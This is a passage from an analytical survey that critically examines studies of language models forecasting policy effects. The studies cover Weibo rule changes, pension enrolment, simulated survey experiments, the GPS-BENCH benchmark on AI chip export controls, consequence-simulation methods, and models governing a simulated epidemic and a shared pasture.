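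| Forecaster | Days 1–14 | Days 29–90 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 70.0% | 63.3% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.3% | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 56.7% | 46.7% | 51.7% |
| 12 people, on average | 51.2% | 48.7% | 50.0% |
| Always "increase" | 40.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3.6 | 53.3% | 25.0% | 39.2% |

GPT-6 Astra did best, and it is much newer than any model in the forty-policy benchmark. But its lead over the human average was only about seven questions out of 40. Even if the questions had been independent, which they were not, chance could have moved a score like Astra's by about 15 percentage points either way.

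Two of the five policy changes account for 13 of the 16 correct "increase" answers. In November 2023 Weibo let more users write notes, and in May 2025 it began to pay 5 to 50 yuan for approved ones. Predicting "increase" for these two changes and "stable" for everything else would have been right 60% of the time. That rule is easier to find in hindsight, but it is close to common sense, since people usually do more of something when they are allowed or paid to do it.

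The later window matters more to lawmakers, because a law usually lasts longer than two weeks. In 7 of 20 cases, the direction changed between the first two weeks and days 29 to 90. For example, submissions fell at first after Weibo began labelling companies' responses, but were later stable. Someone who waited two weeks and assumed the direction would stay the same would have been right about the later window 65% of the time. GPT-6 Astra was right 63.3% of the time without waiting, so its forecast was roughly as useful as two weeks of data. Such a forecast would be valuable for a law that is hard to reverse.

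Three limitations weaken the result a little. The policy changes date from 2023 to 2025, so GPT-6 Astra's training text may include news of what followed, although it is unlikely to contain the researchers' daily counts. The researchers also chose the 20% band for "stable" after seeing how the answers would divide. Finally, the correct answers depend on estimates of what would have happened without each policy, and other events on Weibo could have skewed those estimates.

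The models were much worse at predicting when activity would change. In a separate task, they suggested settings for a simulation of Weibo's contributors, and the researchers adjusted those settings to fit the first 10 or 30 days of real data. The simulation then produced daily forecasts for the following 20 or 60 days. Their correlation with the real data averaged between −0.10 and 0.16, depending on the model and the outcome, so the forecasts missed most of the peaks and falls. An official could use the predicted direction to choose which outcomes to monitor, but the daily forecasts were too inaccurate to show when problems would arise.

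### Predicting who joins a pension scheme

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Anticipate Behavioral Responses to Social Policies?*, predicted the pension choices of individual flexible workers in China, who have no employer to enrol them in a scheme. These workers can join a cheap scheme with low benefits, join the better scheme for employees and pay the whole contribution themselves, or join neither.

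The researchers took 15,672 workers from a 2019 household survey and held back 2,350 for the final test. For each worker, they gave a model details such as income, family, past pension contributions and the rules in the worker's home province. Their own system, FlexPension-LLM, is a version of the open model Qwen 3.5 trained further on the other workers. It got 218 of the 2,350 wrong, while Qwen without the extra training got 698 wrong.

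The paper reports results as F1 scores, which are high when a model finds most of the people who take part and wrongly includes few others. FlexPension-LLM scored 0.93 at predicting whether a worker had joined any scheme. Predicting that every worker had joined one would score about 0.72, because 56% of them had. The model's combined score for participation and choice of scheme was also 0.93 in the main test, but averaged only 0.75 on workers from four other surveys. A model trained on one survey evidently learns some patterns that do not hold in another.

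The models in this test predicted who had joined a pension scheme under existing rules. No rules changed, despite the paper's title. The models could use past participation as one of the clues, and they needed no understanding of policy to predict that someone who had contributed for 14 years without a break was very likely still contributing.

Suppose 560 of 1,000 workers belong to a scheme, and a rise in the minimum contribution makes 40 of them leave. A program that predicts everyone will do the same as last year is right about 960 people, or 96%. But it also predicts that the rise will have no effect, when membership falls by 4 percentage points. A government needs to know about the 40 people this program gets wrong. Li and colleagues leave systematic tests of changed rules to future work, which would better show whether the system can help with policy.

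The system's explanations also deserve some caution. Experts chose them as the most trustworthy in 48.5% of comparisons with explanations from two other models. But FlexPension-LLM learned to explain its answers from examples that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written. When Claude predicted a worker's choice wrongly, which happened in 11% of the examples, the researchers had it write a new explanation that led to the correct answer. A model trained this way may give convincing reasons that played no part in its prediction.

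Newer models did not consistently forecast better in this study. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest combined score, 0.937, while the newer Claude Fable 5 scored 0.900, GPT-5.6 Sol 0.815 and Claude Sonnet 5 0.801. The researchers chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to generate the training explanations, so their prompt may suit older Claude models particularly well.

### Realistic people, wrong effects

A government could also ask a model to play the part of thousands of residents, once with a proposed measure and once without, and compare their answers. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) reported an encouraging early result. GPT-4 simulated the participants in 70 American survey experiments, and its predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. The journal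 version, *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), notes that many of the studies appeared after GPT-4's training data ended, so memorization cannot explain the whole result.

A high correlation does not mean that the predicted effect sizes are right. If a model predicted exactly double the true effect every time, the correlation would still be 1. These experiments also measured how people answer a survey after they read something, which is easier to simulate than how they respond to a fine.

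Governments that want to simulate a new measure usually have no real effect to compare with, so they may check whether the simulated people give realistic answers. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, show why this check can fail. The effect of a measure is the average answer with it minus the average answer without it. The error in the estimated effect is therefore the difference between two errors:

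$$\text{error in effect} = \text{error with the measure} - \text{error without it}$$

Suppose support for a carbon tax is really 60 out of 100, and 62 among people who have read a leaflet. One simulation gives 61 and 68. Both numbers look realistic, but the leaflet's effect comes out as 7 points instead of 2. Another simulation gives 45 and 47. Both numbers are 15 points too low, so the errors cancel out and the estimated effect is correct.

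Li and Ji tested this with an experiment on 59,508 people in 62 countries. Participants received one of 11 messages about climate change or none, then reported their beliefs and their support for climate policies. They could also do a tedious task to have trees planted. Three language models used a profile of each person to simulate their answers on scales from 0 to 100. The researchers compared the models with two ordinary regressions fitted to real participants' answers.

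| | Three language models | Two regressions |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in a person's answer | 24.3–26.1 points | 23.0–23.7 points |
| Average error in a message's effect | 8.7–9.4 points | 4.3–4.4 points |

The models' answers were nearly as realistic as those from the regressions, but the models' errors about the effects were twice as large. Across countries, the realism of the answers and the accuracy of the predicted effects had a correlation of only 0.10, so realism is a poor check on accuracy. The comparison doesn't show that a regression could replace a language model as a forecaster, because the regressions had access to real answers, which nobody would have for a new law.

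Choosing a prompt for its realism could increase the error in predicted effects. The prompt that produced the most realistic answers, which included real answers from six similar people, increased this error in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions about planting trees, the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. A prompt that told the models to reason from values to beliefs to behaviour reduced the error in eight of the nine combinations. Its answers were not consistently more realistic, however, so an official checking for realism might have rejected it.

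The models were worst at predicting what people do. Belief in climate change had a correlation of only 0.11 with planting trees among real participants, compared with 0.39 among people simulated by GPT-4o-mini and 0.75 with the reasoning prompt. The model greatly overstated how much people act on their beliefs. When Li and Ji rewrote messages to argue the opposite, the predicted beliefs usually moved in the right direction, but the predicted behaviour showed no clear pattern.

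All three models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, were small and are now old, so current models may make smaller errors. But the arithmetic is the same for any model, so realistic answers from a newer one still would not prove that its estimated effects are right.

Li and Ji recommend using simulated effects to narrow the options and then testing the best ones on people. A city with ten ideas for reducing late pickups could ask a model to rank them, try the top two at a few daycare centres for a month, and leave some centres unchanged for comparison. The Haifa study was a trial of this kind. It introduced a fine at six centres and left four others without one, so the four avoided the resulting increase in lateness, which persisted at the six.

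## A test of predictions about who a policy affects and what follows

On 7 October 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security barred exports to China of advanced AI chips and the tools to make them, and barred Americans from supporting the production of such chips there. The rule bound exporters directly, but it soon affected firms and governments not named in its text. US chipmakers lobbied for looser limits, chip factories and allied countries changed their supply plans, and China introduced export controls of its own. A forecast of a single direct effect, like those the models made in the test on forty past policies, would have missed most of these effects.

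*GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,233 policy instruments, most of them about AI, and uses the chip rule as its main example. For 679 cases, human annotators used cited documents to record which actors a measure affected, what those actors did, and whether they gained or lost. Systems can learn from measures dated before 2024 and are tested on measures from 2024 onwards.

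In the benchmark's three scored tasks, a model predicts whether a measure will pass, which of 34 kinds of actor it materially affects (insurers, startups and courts, for example), and whether it helps or harms each of them. The model is given the correct list of affected actors for the third task, so a model that omitted insurers in the second can still earn marks for predicting that the measure harms them. Good scores on these two tasks therefore do not guarantee a good combined forecast of who a measure affects and how.

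### Scores beside simple guesses

The table compares the main results with those of a very simple rule. The results without extra training come from an old version of GPT-3.5. Le and colleagues chose that version because its training text was supposed to end in September 2021, before any of the test measures.

| Task | Simple guess | GPT-3.5, no extra training | Highest usable score |
|---|---|---|---|
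| Will it pass? (balanced accuracy) | 0.86, from the jurisdiction alone | 0.80 | 0.89, with background events |
| Whom does it affect? (F1) | About 0.25, from naming everyone | 0.39 | 0.62, another model after training |
| Does it help or harm them? (macro-F1) | 0.39, from always giving the commoner answer | 0.77 | 0.85, another model after training |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of passed and failed measures that the model predicted correctly, so coin-flipping scores 0.50. Jurisdiction predicts the outcome so well because Congress passes so few of its bills. Of 558 AI-related bills in the last six Congresses, 14 became law. Le and colleagues also warn that their summaries reveal the outcome of most US bills. When models saw only the titles of 329 US bills, they scored between 0.51 and 0.55. Some of that drop is expected, since a title contains less information than a summary,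 but the result gives little reason to trust a model's forecast of a vote.

On the second task, a typical measure affects about five of the 34 kinds of actor. Naming all 34 every time would score about 0.25, because it would include everyone affected but also many who are not. GPT-3.5 scored only slightly higher. A small version of the open model Qwen scored 0.62 after training on earlier cases, but it apparently had to choose from 12 broad roles instead of 34, which is easier.

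The labels for this task also include only actors for whom annotators found a documented effect. A model that correctly predicted harm to a group nobody had written about would lose marks. This is a serious drawback in a test of unintended effects, which may go unrecorded for years. In a smaller check of an earlier system, a model found 19 of the 30 parties that the researchers expected four policies to affect. It reliably found the most directly affected parties but more often missed those affected less directly.

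Scores are highest on the third task, but macro-F1 exaggerates the gain over a program that always gives the more common answer. Macro-F1 weights "helps" and "harms" equally, so that program scores only 0.39 even though it is right about 64% of the time. On a larger set of 1,331 measure-actor pairs, it would be right 62% of the time, compared with 59% for DeepSeek-V3 and 68% for a large version of Qwen.

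The small Qwen model reached 86% on the same pairs after training, which corresponds to the 0.85 in the table. However, another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote some of the labels in both the training and test data, so part of the improvement may come from learning how Claude labels things. In a separate test scored only against human labels, training on human labels alone still raised the small model's score from 0.604 to 0.673. Adding Claude's labels to the training raised it to 0.716.

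Knowing what happened afterwards seems to have helped little. In a check of what models knew about events since 2023, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered all six questions correctly. GPT-3.5 answered four, despite its supposed cut-off, so it had some hindsight too. In an earlier version of the benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.82 on judging whether a measure helps or harms someone, against 0.79 for GPT-3.5. The scores are probably close because a reader can often tell the answer from the text. For example, a ban on selling a product harms its sellers. The task therefore probably tests careful reading more than foresight.

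### The chip rule, actor by actor

Le and colleagues also simulated the chip rule, using a language model to play each of ten actors based on documents about that actor's past behaviour. The table groups the ten actors.

| Actor | Predicted position | Predicted effect on the actor |
|---|---|---|
| US executive and Congress | Expand the controls | Benefit |
| US chipmakers and AI labs | Loosen the limits | Harm |
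| China's government | Keep the controls and pursue self-reliance | Benefit |
| Chinese chip factories, AI labs and users | Loosen the limits | Harm |
| Toolmakers in allied countries, such as the Dutch firm ASML | Loosen the limits | Harm |
| TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer | Loosen the limits | Benefit |

The models that played the actors had learned from text written well after 2022, so this was not a real forecast. Most of the answers are also easy. The interesting answers concern China's government and TSMC, which might gain from how others adapt, rather than selling less because they lost an argument in Washington.

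The benchmark can record only a single plus or minus for China's government, even though forecasts of harm and of gain could both be right. The government was harmed in 2022, when it lost access to chips that its firms and army wanted, but it may gain in 2032 if the controls push Chinese companies to build competitive chips.

The evidence for an answer can also come from a different policy. Le and colleagues support the prediction that the 2022 export rule would harm US chipmakers by citing Nvidia's later $5.5 billion write-down on its H20 chip. That loss followed a new restriction in 2025, so it shows that export controls can hurt Nvidia but does not measure the effect of the 2022 rule.

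Some of the benchmark's other labels raise the same problem. The benchmark labels Intel as harmed by the Chips and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories, because the government later converted Intel's grants into a stake of about 10% in the company. A different administration might not have converted them. Annotators recorded what they thought each law had changed, without a comparison group like the one economists used in San Francisco.

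### What the benchmark does not score

The system also outputs mechanisms, such as higher costs or retaliation, and wider effects, such as changes in trade or jobs, and links them into chains of several steps. Le and colleagues do not score any of this. A model could predict that the chip rule would harm Nvidia because Chinese customers would sue it, and still get full marks.

The benchmark sorts effects by causal depth, from D1 for what a measure directly requires to D4 for its consequences in the wider economy. One of its maps starts with China's 2023 limits on exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. In this map, the limits lead to a shortage for defence suppliers, then to allied countries bringing production home, and finally to a price spike and a split between the two sides' technology. The labels show each effect's place in the chain, but they do not test whether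 a model could have predicted each step from the one before it.

The totals for the wider world are also crude, because every effect counts equally, whatever its size. For the Chips and Science Act, the researchers' pluses and minuses add up to −3 for the economy and public finances, largely because rival subsidies in other countries each count as a minus. A $6.6 billion award to TSMC's Arizona factories counts as one plus, so a minor inconvenience to someone else would cancel it.

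Two experiments in the appendix come closer to testing a chain of effects. In the first, models predicted the secondary effects of a measure by choosing each actor's response from 15 public actions, such as complying, lobbying or suing. The best score was 0.25, compared with 0.12 for always answering "comply". In slightly more than half of the 2,466 cases, the actor took no public action. In one run, Qwen correctly predicted inaction in only 1% of those cases. A model that predicts a response from every actor to every measure will catch many real reactions, but an official who relied on it would also prepare for many reactions, such as lawsuits, that never happen.

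In the second experiment, one model predicted an actor's response in a sentence or two, and another judged from that response whether the actor had gained or lost. Accuracy was 62%, the same as always giving the more common answer. Le and colleagues interpret this as the compounding of errors described in the San Francisco case, but some of the lost accuracy probably comes from a change of question. The second model had to assess the effect of the response, while the correct answers concerned the effect of the law. If a chip rule harms Nvidia and Nvidia successfully lobbies for an exemption, the response helps Nvidia even though the law harms it.

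### Why background events helped one forecast and harmed another

The researchers also gave models a list of events that preceded each measure. This raised the score for predicting whether a measure would pass from 0.80 to 0.89. On 17 measures that had such lists, the list lowered the score for predicting benefit or harm in all three models, from 0.81 to 0.76 for GPT-3.5, from 0.85 to 0.78 for DeepSeek and from 0.81 to 0.75 for Qwen.

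Le and colleagues explain this by saying that the two forecasts depend on different things. Recent events reveal the timing and political pressure that determine whether a measure passes, but whether it helps or harms a company depends on what the measure requires. For example, news of a spying scandal makes a chip ban more likely but does not change who sells the chips, and a model may give the scandal too much weight when predicting who the ban will harm.

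The explanation is plausible, but 17 measures are too few to establish it, and all three models answered questions about the same 17. When a separate model answered for each actor alone, the background made almost no difference. The gain in predicting passage is only 0.03 more than the jurisdiction alone provides. Part of that gain could come from publicity, since researchers can list a bill's background only if somebody has written about it, and bills that nobody writes about probably tend to fail.

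An official could still easily ask a language model about a measure's effects twice, once with the political history and once with only its text. If the answers differ, the official can look for the event in that history that changed them.

### One model or a separate agent for each actor

In these tests, simulating a law with a single prompt that covered every affected party worked better than giving each party its own agent, a copy of the model that answers only for that party. With GPT-3.5, the single prompt scored 0.77 on benefit and harm, and separate agents scored 0.65. The agents scored 0.64 when they could see each other's answers and revise once, and 0.70 with three rounds of messages. DeepSeek and Qwen also did best with a single prompt.

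One reason is that an agent asked "Are you affected?" tends to answer yes, whereas a model that sees all 34 kinds of actor together has to pick out the few that matter. Gains and losses are also often relative. For example, a limit on large platforms may help their smaller competitors, which is easier to see when the model considers both groups together.

More conversation between the agents did not fix this. In an experiment on 20 measures, scores fell from 0.735 to 0.65 when agents tried to persuade one another and stayed at about 0.73 when they argued against each other. In another run, with 4,254 messages, 77% of the recipients already agreed with the sender. In the chip simulation, the ten actors sent 270 messages without changing anyone's position. Conversation did help when each agent could see only the part of a measure that concerned it, because the agents then had new information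 to share.

Separate agents can also suggest who might cooperate with whom, but their suggestions depend heavily on the instructions. In a version with 13 actors, the agents formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both an American and a Chinese actor. When the researchers told each agent to include a rival, 37 of 72 coalitions included both. An official who saw only one of these results could misjudge whether a deal with China was possible.

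Simulated deals can also be convincing but wrong. In one conversation about the chip rule, the agent for the US government first proposed extending the limits to two weaker chips, the A800 and H800. The chipmakers' agent offered it data and help with lobbying allies, and the government's agent settled for a more finely adjusted rule. In October 2023, the real US government extended the limits to both chips.

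Another simulation did better. Agents for Nvidia and Microsoft each proposed working with the other on the NAIRR pilot, a US programme that gives researchers access to computing power. Nvidia did contribute $30 million and Microsoft $20 million, but Le and colleagues point out that the companies made separate commitments to the programme, not a deal with each other. A drafter would need to know this, because a government can encourage separate contributions by inviting companies to join a programme, whereas a private deal between two large firms might require advice from a competition lawyer.

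### Imagining consequences before answering

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reactive Safety*, tried to make a model's advice safer by predicting what would happen if someone followed that advice. The model first answers a request. A second model, which can be a copy of the first, then lists events that the answer could cause, then events that those could cause, and so on. It labels each event with a likelihood (low, medium or high), a severity and a timescale (days, months or years). The search stops at a set depth or when every new event is unlikely.

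The system then selects the most likely and most severe events and predicts how particular groups, such as small business owners, would experience them. The first model uses this feedback to rewrite its answer. For rent control, the method might predict that capping rents would lead landlords to sell flats, which would raise rents elsewhere. A drafter could then add a limit on sales before a vote.

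The number of events grows quickly. If each one leads to three more, there are 81 at the fourth step, and nobody has time to check them all. The system has to use its own labels to choose which to keep, so an important effect that the model wrongly labels unlikely may never reach the person who asked.

To test the method, Sun and colleagues took 100 requests from each of three existing safety tests and had GPT-4o choose the better of two answers. When GPT-4o-mini both answered and imagined the consequences, the method won 99%, 61% and 50% of comparisons against an approach in which several copies of a model debate the answer. Some of the remaining comparisons were ties, but it lost 39% on the third test. Many of the requests are openly harmful, such as how to frame someone for a crime, so a model has little need to simulate the next five years to see the problem.

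They also built a set of 100 requests that look harmless but could lead to harm later, in areas such as education, work and relationships. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the requests and people checked them. The method improved accuracy at recognising the harmful ones by over 20%. This test is closer to the problem of unintended effects than the others, but its labels favour the method. Before people labelled a request, a language model generated its possible long-term consequences, and the annotators checked whether the reasoning led to a plausible harm. A system that generates consequences in a similar way has a good chance of agreeing with their labels.

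Sun and colleagues do not report how many of the 100 requests are harmless, either. If few are, a program that flagged every request would also do well, but a city using it would get a warning about every ordinance, including the good ones.

Both evaluations defined success as agreement with a grader, which was GPT-4o in one and people guided by a model's reasoning in the other. Neither evaluation tested what happened when someone followed the advice.

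The only comparison with real events is the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the carmaker programmed its cars to reduce emissions during official tests. The researchers described the plan without naming the company or the year. The model first offered to help design the software, but strongly advised against the idea after predicting investigations and public anger. These consequences match what happened, but the scandal is so famous that removing the name does little to hide it. One well-chosen case also cannot show how often the method would predict harms that never happened.

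Of the mistakes the researchers found in the imagined events, 71.6% were errors of causation, where one event would not lead to the next. Only 5.4% concerned timing and 1.4% concerned facts. These percentages do not measure how many of the chains were wrong. Fact-checking each event separately would probably miss most of these mistakes. For example, "landlords sell flats" and "rents fall" could both be true in some city even if the first did not cause the second.

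A good prediction does not guarantee a good answer either. In one request, a man planning to rob a shop asked how long his cousin should wait in the car. The system predicted the effects on the neighbourhood reasonably well. In its revised answer, it urged him to reconsider, then recommended keeping the wait as short as possible. Similarly, a model could predict that landlords would convert their flats and still leave the clause unchanged.

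### Models as assessors of proposals

Officials can also ask a model to rate a proposal, which is quicker than asking it for a chain of effects. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) gave six commercial models the same instructions and asked them to score laws from 0 to 100 for their relevance to five goals, including competition and national security. This task required the models only to read the text, not to forecast effects.

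Their scores still differed widely. On the AI provisions of a US defence bill, Gemini 3 Pro gave national security 71.3, while DeepSeek-V3.2 gave it 38.75 and gave civil rights zero. GPT-5.2 gave the same provisions 46 for safety, which some of the other models scored very low. For the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which restricts large online platforms, Gemini and Grok 4.1 both gave competition 100 and gave industrial policy 2.5 and 0 respectively.

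The scores may differ partly because the models use the scale differently. If Gemini generally gives higher scores than DeepSeek, a 71 from Gemini could mean the same as a 39 from DeepSeek. But an official who uses only one model couldn't know that, and a bill that needs 50 points to go forward would pass with Gemini and fail with DeepSeek. Carvão and colleagues did not test how much the scores change with the wording of the prompt, which may cause further differences.

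They compared the models with their own program, which measures how closely a law's wording matches a description of each goal. It gave the Digital Markets Act 50.31 for competition and 39.24 for industrial policy. These scores are more even than the models' scores but not necessarily more accurate, since the method tends to push all scores towards the middle. It also does not distinguish between clauses that promote something and clauses that restrict it, so a law abolishing whistleblower protection could score as high on that subject as a law creating it.

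Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, go further by using a model to estimate how much good a policy would do. They start with short stories about harms from AI in the news media, set in the United States about five years ahead. One set of stories concerns political manipulation. Members of the public had suggested 31 remedies for it, such as requiring publishers to disclose their use of AI. These remedies can be combined in 2³¹ ways, or just over two billion.

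For each combination of policies it tries, the system has a language model rewrite the stories as if those policies were in force. Another model, adjusted to match public ratings, scores the severity of the harm and the number of people affected, each from 1 to 5. The benefit is the drop in these scores, with severity weighted 0.65 and the number of people 0.35. If severity fell from 4 to 3 and the number of people stayed the same, the benefit would be 0.65. The system then subtracts the expert-rated cost, adds points for public support, and searches for combinations with a high total.

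Barnett and colleagues state that this measures perceived rather than actual harm reduction, and they intend it only for choosing which policies to study properly. That limited use is reasonable because two billion combinations are too many for any committee to review, and suggestions from people outside government may include options that experts had ignored.

The stories are weak evidence that a policy works. The method assumes that the rewritten version shows the policy reducing the harm to some degree. It also removes stories that the scoring model rates as implausible, but this removed fewer than 0.1% of them. A language model can write a believable story about almost any policy succeeding, and presumably about the same policy failing. Comparing the two would be more informative.

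The score can also leave out side effects. One suggestion from the public was that the government take legal action against news organisations that spread fake news. A story about this policy could end with less political manipulation but editors too frightened to report on a minister. The manipulation score would improve, and the formula doesn't require the model to count the missing reports.

### Convincing chains and correct ones

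Many researchers who simulate society with language models test their simulations only by whether they look believable. Le and colleagues cite a review of 35 such studies, 15 of which used no other test. Their own appendix contains a good example of why this is risky.

In an earlier project they wrote 57 chains describing how rules and safeguards fail. For example, a country requires its cloud companies to report large AI training runs. A developer rents computers abroad, which the reporting rule does not cover, so a risky run goes unseen. Each chain had five links. The first three described the events, and the last two gave the type of failure and the weakest point in the rule. A language model then tried to refute every link and rejected any that lacked enough evidence.

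No chain passed this test. The researchers then repeated it, giving the judge a quotation from the source, the reason each link should hold, and an alternative explanation.

| Link | Survived without explanation | Survived with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in the rule leads to a new danger | 91% | 83% |
| Danger escapes the safeguard | 79% | 91% |
| Failed safeguard leads to harm | 63% | 100% |
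| Harm fits the named type of failure | 39% | 77% |
| Type of failure points to the weakest part | 16% | 65% |
| All five links | 0 of 57 | 27 of 57 |

Some of the improvement is legitimate, because a judge should accept a claim more readily after seeing evidence for it. But the events were the same both times. The researchers argued for them better the second time, and a language model can produce arguments of that kind for a false chain too. Le and colleagues accept that the second test shows only whether a link is defensible.

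The researchers also compared a model's diagnoses with official inquiries into 11 failures, including the Fukushima nuclear accident and Robodebt, an Australian scheme that wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients. The model was given a neutral description of the facts and asked to identify which safeguard had failed. Its answer matched the inquiry's finding in 8 of the 11 cases. The researchers' own labels matched in only 4 of the 8 cases they had coded. A model might therefore help find the weak point in a rule, but these failures are all well known, and the inquiries' conclusions are probably in its training text.

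Forecasts recorded before the outcome would avoid that problem. Le and colleagues have kept 68 dated predictions about pending measures, but these cover only whether the measures pass. They plan to score them after the current US Congress ends on 3 January 2027. For the next chip rule, researchers could also record predictions of which firms will lose sales, by how much, and whether China will restrict exports of a named metal within a year. A prediction that "tensions will rise" would be useless because almost any later event would seem to confirm it.

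## How far ahead models look when they govern simulated societies

A language model that can forecast a law's later effects may still neglect them when it has to choose a policy. Researchers have tested this by putting models in charge of simulated cities, lakes and workplaces, where a year passes quickly and a bad decision harms no real people.

### Three causes of a short-sighted choice

Suppose a government can adopt one of two policies. Policy A brings a benefit of 10 a year for three years and then a loss of 8 a year for seven. Policy B brings a loss of 5 a year for three years and then a benefit of 6 a year for seven.

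| Running total after | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 30 | −15 |
| 6 years | 6 | 3 |
| 7 years | −2 | 9 |
| 10 years | −26 | 27 |

A government picks A if it looks three years ahead and B if it looks ten years ahead. A would still be narrowly ahead in a review after six years. *Short-horizon reasoning* means choosing by near-term results while neglecting later costs or benefits. It can lead a model to pick A for three reasons.

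The model may not predict the loss. If someone asks what A will do, it describes three good years and assumes they will continue.

The model may also foresee the loss but discount it by giving later years less weight. If each year counts 10% less than the year before, B still scores higher, at 9.3 to −3.3. If each year counts 20% less, A scores higher, at 8.2 to −0.1. Some discounting is reasonable because distant forecasts are less certain, so picking A is not always a mistake.

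Or the model may plan one step at a time. In the first year it compares 10 with −5 and picks A, even if it could have described the year-four loss if asked. By year four it may be too late to switch. Repealing San Francisco's rent control, for example, would not have turned condominiums back into rented flats.

An official can tell these causes apart by asking the model to write out both policies year by year and then recommend one. If the model leaves out the losses, it failed to predict them. If it lists them and still recommends A, it is discounting them. If it recommends B in writing but picks A when it governs one year at a time, its planning is at fault. The remedy for the first fault is better information about how the policy works, for the second it is weighting the losses differently, and for the third it is a procedure that compares the full course of each policy before the first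 decision.

### A mayor in a simulated epidemic

In *AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics*, Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan (2026) had GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, play the mayor of a city of one million people. Each week, the model received the latest case numbers, its previous shutdown level and information from its memory about a few past weeks, mostly recent ones. It set a new shutdown level between 0 and 100% and predicted that week's cases with and without the shutdown. Each run lasted a simulated year, and the model started making decisions in week six.

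A standard set of equations determined how the disease spread. On each day,

$$\text{new infections} = \beta_0 \, b \, g \, \epsilon \, \frac{SI}{N}$$

Here $S$ is the number of people who can still catch the disease, $I$ the number who are infectious and $N$ the population. The basic rate $\beta_0$ is 0.2, so at the start an infectious person infects about two others over ten days. A shutdown of strength $G$ multiplies the rate by $g = 1 - 0.8G$, so closing everything cuts the rate by 80%. Random daily variation is $\epsilon$, and $b$ represents people's own caution. In one version of the city, people ignored the disease and $b$ stayed at 1. In the other, $b$ fell as cases rose, and at 2,000 cases a day caution alone halved the spread.

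With these numbers, early infections double about every 11 days in a fully open city, and a shutdown of about 63% would stop the growth. A mayor who waits three extra weeks therefore faces more than three times as many infections.

Without added guidance, the model mostly reacted, tightening restrictions when cases rose and relaxing them when cases fell. Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan then added a paragraph about feedback loops to the prompt: infections lead to more infections, immunity slows the spread and, for the second city, people become careless when cases fall. They also tried averaging the decisions of ten copies of the model.

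| Who governs | Total cases where people ignore the disease | Total cases where people become cautious |
|---|---|---|
| One model, with explanation | About a third fewer | About a third fewer |
| Ten copies, no explanation | About a third more | Slightly more |
| Ten copies, with explanation | About half as many | About a third fewer |

All comparisons are with one model that received no explanation. The ten copies may have done badly because averaging removed the occasional early overreaction, which is useful in an epidemic. Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan suggest instead that a single poor decision, such as lifting all restrictions, can distort the average. That seems unlikely to explain much, because if nine copies choose a 60% shutdown and one chooses none, the average is still 54%.

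The explanation probably improved the model's timing. In the city with cautious residents, the informed model had far fewer cases with about the same average reduction in transmission, because it acted sooner. The result from the other city is harder to interpret because the informed model imposed stricter shutdowns there. The study counted infections but not closed businesses, so shutting the city all year would have produced the best result. The added paragraph also stated that stronger shutdowns mean fewer future infections, so it may have worked partly as a hint to be strict.

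Some of the original model's slowness may also have come from its instructions. The prompt instructed it to keep the city open by default and to act only when case numbers clearly justified it. The required forecast covered one week, so the model had no instruction to consider the following month. The prompt also gave 700 flu cases a week as normal, but the paper describes the epidemic case count in the prompt as a daily average. A model that compared the two numbers directly would have underestimated the epidemic sevenfold, and an unchecked outbreak takes about a month to grow that much.

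When the weeks it remembered contained more cases, the model tended to choose weaker restrictions. Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan think it may have come to treat high numbers as normal. A model monitoring a housing law could similarly accept a slow loss of rental homes because the previous year was also bad. A threshold that the legislature set in advance would not shift in this way.

### Five shepherds and one pasture

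An earlier paper, *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024), tested whether models could avoid destroying a resource they shared. In its simulation, GovSim, several copies of a model talk to one another as they fish a lake, graze sheep on a pasture, or run factories that pollute.

The pasture holds up to 100 hectares of grass. Each sheep eats one hectare a month, and the remaining grass then doubles, up to the 100-hectare limit. Five shepherds with ten sheep each can continue forever, because they leave 50 hectares, which grow back to 100. If each keeps 12 sheep, they leave 40 hectares in the first month, which grow back to 80, and 20 in the second, which grow back to 40. In the third month, the sheep need 60 hectares, so they eat all 40 and none grows back. Each shepherd's sheep have then eaten 32 hectares, compared with 120 over a full year for a shepherd with ten sheep.

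Most models failed this test in 2024, and even the best kept the resource from running out in fewer than 54% of runs. Survival improved when the researchers added a prompt based on universalisation, the moral idea of asking what would happen if everyone did the same. The prompt included how much each agent could take before the resource would shrink, so the agents had less to forecast themselves. This fits the epidemic result, where a short explanation of the system also helped. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) likewise suggests that the agents may fail because they cannot predict the long-term consequences of their actions.

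But a pasture can collapse even when the shepherds are not short-sighted. Suppose one of them foresees the collapse perfectly but expects the other four to keep 15 sheep each. Those 60 sheep will ruin the pasture whatever the fifth shepherd does, so a shepherd who holds back only gets less before it collapses. The remedy in that case is an enforceable limit on sheep, not a better forecast. A drafter who uses such a simulation should therefore ask the agents what they expected, as well as measure how long the grass lasted.

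The low survival rates are also out of date. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses GovSim to study how relationships between agents affect cooperation. It places three or five agents in the fishery and varies who is connected to whom. Its models include GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3, which are well behind this year's strongest models. There seem to be no published GovSim results for the strongest models, and the 2024 figures are a poor basis for predicting how they would manage a fishery.

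### Looking ahead before the first step

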